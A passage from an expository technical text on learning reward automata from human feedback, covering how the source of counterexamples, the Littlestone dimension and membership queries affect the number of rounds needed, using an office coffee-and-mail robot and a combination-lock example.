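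Allowing a sixth state would add many rivals. Suppose picking up mail first leads from Empty to the new state. The table records only that the sequences m and md are worth 0, which leaves 5,184 ways to fill in the new state's five transitions. In one of them, picking up coffee in the new state leads to Both, so mcd is worth 2. If that rival were correct, comparing mcd with cd would refute the hypothesis.

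The learner could keep adding states, but the number of candidates grows quickly and there is always a larger size that it has not tried. Eliminating every rival up to a given size gives the same guarantee as a conformance suite with that limit, and somebody still has to vouch that the limit is high enough. Checking only some of the candidates gives a weaker guarantee. In another of Shehab and colleagues' experiments, more than 150,000 candidates fitted the initial data, and the researchers kept 10,000.

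Shah and colleagues suggest finishing with extra tests drawn from a fixed distribution, which give a PAC guarantee even if the target is not among the candidates. In the office, such tests would find an error in L\*'s second hypothesis after about ten comparisons on average, even though every automaton of the same size that fits the answers agrees with that hypothesis.

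## Braverman and colleagues: how the source of counterexamples affects the number of rounds

Random tests, rollouts and targeted searches can refute the same wrong hypothesis with different counterexamples. L\* can learn from any of them because it can follow up each one with membership queries, but a learner that only proposes hypotheses depends much more on where its counterexamples come from. In *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited*, Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026) work out how many rounds such a learner needs, where a round is one hypothesis and the teacher's reply.

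### A hostile teacher and a random one

Their simplest example works like the combination lock described earlier, which has one secret sequence of ten events among 9,765,625 candidates. The learner must propose one candidate in each round.

Suppose the learner proposes sequence A while the secret is B. The hypothesis and the target disagree only on A and B. A hostile teacher always returns A and says that it is worth nothing, which rules out only A. With *n* candidates, this teacher can force *n* − 1 rounds. A teacher who picks one of the two sequences at random returns B half the time, and B reveals the secret. The learner then needs at most three rounds on average, two with wrong proposals and one with the correct proposal.

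Angluin and Dohrn (2017) had already proved a general result of this kind in *The Power of Random Counterexamples*. In the worst case, the number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of candidates, *n*, but if the teacher draws counterexamples at random from a known distribution, log₂ *n* rounds are enough on average.

Even with few rounds, each one can take a lot of work. Only two in 9,765,625 sequences of ten events are counterexamples, so a person who had to find one by judging random sequences would make about 4.9 million judgements per round.

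The hostile teacher is so powerful partly because the learner may propose only candidates. Angluin showed in 1988 that a learner that can propose any set of sequences needs at most about log₂ *n* rounds, even with a hostile teacher. The learner proposes the set of sequences that most of the remaining candidates accept, so every counterexample eliminates at least half of them. For the lock, the majority rejects everything, so the only counterexample is the secret, and the learner finds it in one round. But there may be no small automaton that matches a majority vote among many automata. Braverman and colleagues give a similar example with rankings, where a majority vote can put x above y, y above z and z above x. They therefore allow the learner to propose only candidates.

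### Which sources are symmetric

Braverman and colleagues call a source of counterexamples symmetric if swapping the hypothesis and the target would not change the probability of any counterexample. The random teacher is symmetric, but the hostile teacher is not, because it always returns the sequence that the hypothesis rewards. A teacher is also symmetric if it always returns the first sequence in a fixed list on which the two automata differ, or the simplest counterexample by some fixed measure.

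REMAP's random tests are symmetric because the program draws the sequences without regard to either automaton. The W-method's tests are generally not symmetric, because a program computes them from the hypothesis and would compute different ones from the target.

Rollouts of a policy trained on the hypothesis are generally not symmetric either. Braverman and colleagues do not discuss such rollouts, so this is our inference. The table shows what happens in an office where a plant stands on the shortest route and the mail is off it. In the second and fourth rows, the hypothesis and the person's wishes are swapped.

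| Hypothesis | Automaton that matches the person's wishes | Rollout | Value under the hypothesis | Value to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant-blind | Full seven-state automaton | cmpd | 2 | 0 |
| Full seven-state automaton | Plant-blind | cmd | 2 | 2 |
| Mail-blind | Full seven-state automaton | cd | 1 | 1 |
| Full seven-state automaton | Mail-blind | cmd | 2 | 1 |

A symmetric source would treat both rows of a pair alike, but here only one row of each pair gives a counterexample.

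On the combination lock, rollouts provide the same counterexamples as the hostile teacher. A policy trained on the hypothesis that A earns the reward will produce A, the person will say that A is worth nothing, and the learner will have ruled out only one candidate. Proposing that nothing earns a reward does not help, because training a policy on that hypothesis does not make it more likely to produce B.

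Braverman and colleagues have a different application in mind, in which users flag bad answers from a language model. If the users choose their prompts independently of the model, the source can be symmetric, because the model determines only the answers. This reasoning doesn't apply to a robot, because its policy determines the run that the person sees.

### The Littlestone dimension

With a symmetric source, the number of rounds depends on the Littlestone dimension of the set of candidates. This dimension is defined using trees of questions about the values of sequences. Each question has two possible answers, and every path through a tree must fit at least one candidate. The dimension is the largest number of questions that every path in such a tree can have.

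For example, take the office target, the plant-blind and mail-blind hypotheses, and a fourth automaton that ignores both plants and mail. Two questions tell them apart:

- What is cmd worth?
  - If 2, what is cpd worth?
    - 0: the target
    - 1: the plant-blind hypothesis
  - If 1, what is cpd worth?
    - 0: the mail-blind hypothesis
    - 1: the automaton that ignores both

Every path has two questions, so the dimension is at least 2. It cannot be 3, because a tree with three questions on every path has eight ends and needs eight candidates. The combination lock has millions of candidates but a dimension of only 1, because once a sequence is found to earn the reward, only one candidate is left and that path ends.

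Braverman and colleagues prove that, for a finite set of candidates with dimension *d*, the learner needs at most 2*d* + 1 rounds on average if the source is symmetric and each counterexample comes with its correct value. They also show that some symmetric sources force an average of at least *d*/2 rounds.

The proof uses a sequence on which the hypothesis and the target disagree. Some candidates agree with the hypothesis about this sequence, and others agree with the target. These two groups cannot both have dimension *d*, because a question about the sequence, followed by the trees for the two groups, would then make a tree of depth *d* + 1.

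If the learner and an opponent choose the hypothesis and the target independently, with the same probabilities, then the symmetry of the source makes the target's group no more likely than the hypothesis's group to keep dimension *d*. The target's group therefore keeps it at most half the time. By a standard theorem of game theory, the learner can then choose its hypothesis so that, whatever the target, the dimension falls with probability at least one half in each round. Each drop takes at most two rounds on average, and the learner needs one more round to propose the last remaining candidate.

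The bound is three rounds for the lock and five for the four office automata. The bound of five doesn't help, because the learner could try all four automata in four rounds. The result is useful only when the number of candidates is large relative to the dimension.

Chase and Freitag (2019) point out in *Bounds in Query Learning* that the dimension of a set of automata is at most the base-2 logarithm of their number. For the office, there are about 1.1 × 10³⁰ different automata with up to seven states, five events and three values, so the dimension is at most 99 and the average number of rounds is at most 199. Before each proposal, the learner would have to compare all the remaining candidates with one another, which no computer could do by listing them.

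The number of rounds also greatly underestimates how much work a human teacher would do. Under REMAP's formula, with ε and δ both at 0.05, a hypothesis proposed in the hundredth round has to pass 1,447 tests, which take four hours at ten seconds each. A hypothesis that passes may still be wrong, because Braverman and colleagues let the teacher accept one that is good enough.

We extend the proof to a learner that combines rollouts with random tests. Suppose the learner chooses random tests with probability *q* in each round, and also uses them whenever the rollouts reveal no error. If it chooses its hypotheses as the theorem prescribes, the dimension falls with probability at least *q*/2 in each round, so the learner needs at most 2*d*/*q* + 1 rounds on average.

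### Why the set of candidates must be finite

The theorem fails for an infinite set, even if the dimension is 1. Suppose the secret sequence can have any length and the tests favour short sequences, as REMAP's do. If the learner proposes a secret with two events and the real one has ten, the counterexample will nearly always be the learner's own proposal. With the distribution used earlier for the office, the counterexample would be the real secret only about once in 2.3 million rounds.

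In a finite set, the learner can avoid this problem by proposing the least likely sequence first, because the real secret is then at least as likely as the proposal to be returned as the counterexample. On the lock, a rule that Braverman and colleagues give for random counterexamples is equivalent to this strategy. But an infinite set has no least likely sequence, and whatever the learner proposes, the real secret may be far less likely.

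*Applications of Littlestone dimension to query learning and to compression* (Chase, Freitag and Reyzin, 2023) bounds the average number of rounds for infinite sets by also drawing the target at random. A bound on the average does not limit the number of rounds for any particular person's wishes. To use the theorem of Braverman and colleagues, somebody has to set a limit on the number of states, as with the W-method.

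### What membership queries change

Membership queries make the source of counterexamples much less important. *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* contains a machine-checked bound for L#, a relative of L\* that stores its answers in a tree. With *e* possible events, a target with *n* states on the Mealy model and counterexamples of at most *m* events, L# needs at most

(*e* + 1) × *n*(*n* + 1) + (*n* + 1) × ⌈log₂ *m*⌉ + 1

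queries of both kinds together. The office target has five states if the rewards are on the transitions. If every counterexample has at most three events, the bound is 193 queries. Counterexamples of eight events raise it to 199, and 1,000-step episodes raise it only to 241. The source affects the bound only through the length of the counterexamples, because L# repeatedly halves the part of the sequence in which the error must lie.

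For a learner that can ask both membership and equivalence queries, Chase and Freitag prove a bound that does not depend on the length of the counterexamples. However, their bound on the number of hypotheses grows like *n* log *n*, whereas L\* needs at most *n*.

### Counterexamples without the correct value

A person may notice that the hypothesis gives a run the wrong value but not say what the right value is. This makes no difference if there are only two possible values. For *k* possible values, Braverman and colleagues prove that on the order of *d* × *k* × log *k* rounds are enough on average, again for a finite set of candidates and a symmetric source. For some sets of candidates, no learner can do substantially better.

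A rough count explains the extra factors. Suppose there are *k*^*d* candidates, and each counterexample eliminates only those that give the run the same wrong value as the hypothesis, about one in *k*. After *t* rounds, about *k*^*d* × (1 − 1/*k*)^*t* candidates remain, which falls to one when *t* is about *d* × *k* × ln *k*. With *d* = 5 and *k* = 11, that is about 132 rounds. With correct values, the average would be at most 11 rounds.

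A preference falls between these two kinds of feedback. Suppose the possible values are 0 to 4, the hypothesis gives a run the value 2, and the person compares the run with a reference trajectory worth 2. If the person finds the run worse, its value must be 0 or 1. If the person said only that 2 is wrong, 3 and 4 would also be possible. A comparison between two runs of unknown value is harder to use, because it can show that the hypothesis ranks them in the wrong order without showing which value is wrong.

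The formal analysis that covers L# also uses a number-guessing game to show how much directional feedback helps. A learner trying to find a teacher's number between 1 and 100 may need 100 guesses if the teacher says only "wrong", but needs at most seven if the teacher says "too high" or "too low".

As with REMAP's random tests, a learner with a reference trajectory for each possible value can find a run's correct value by comparing the run with about log₂ *k* of them. By our reasoning, it would then need on the order of *d* rounds and *d* × log *k* comparisons, instead of *d* × *k* × log *k* rounds. If the person can give a run's value as a number, a single membership query replaces the comparisons for that run.

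### Teachers who only say no

As we saw with the combination lock, no learner can succeed with a polynomial number of queries if the teacher rejects wrong hypotheses without counterexamples. The proof in *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* also covers learners that ask membership queries.

In the proof, the teacher keeps a list of possible secrets instead of choosing one in advance. When the learner asks about a sequence, the teacher says that it earns nothing and crosses it off the list. When the learner proposes an automaton, the teacher says no and crosses off one sequence of the right length that the automaton accepts, if there is one. As long as two sequences remain on the list, the learner cannot know which is the secret. Making the secret one event longer adds only one state to the target but multiplies the number of possible secrets by five.

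In Angluin's original 1988 argument, the learner can also ask for sequences that its hypothesis wrongly accepts, but this does not help because the teacher can return a sequence that rules out at most one candidate. Counterexamples that show only overvaluing errors are therefore not enough to learn every automaton efficiently.

We infer from the proof that learning an automaton with only twelve states can require millions of answers from a human teacher when a program chooses the runs. A person who judges such a run is answering a membership query, whether the run comes from a random test, a test suite, a rollout or a search. On the lock, each answer eliminates at most one candidate, and a comparison between two runs eliminates at most two. A person who knows the secret sequence could avoid answering so many queries by demonstrating it once.
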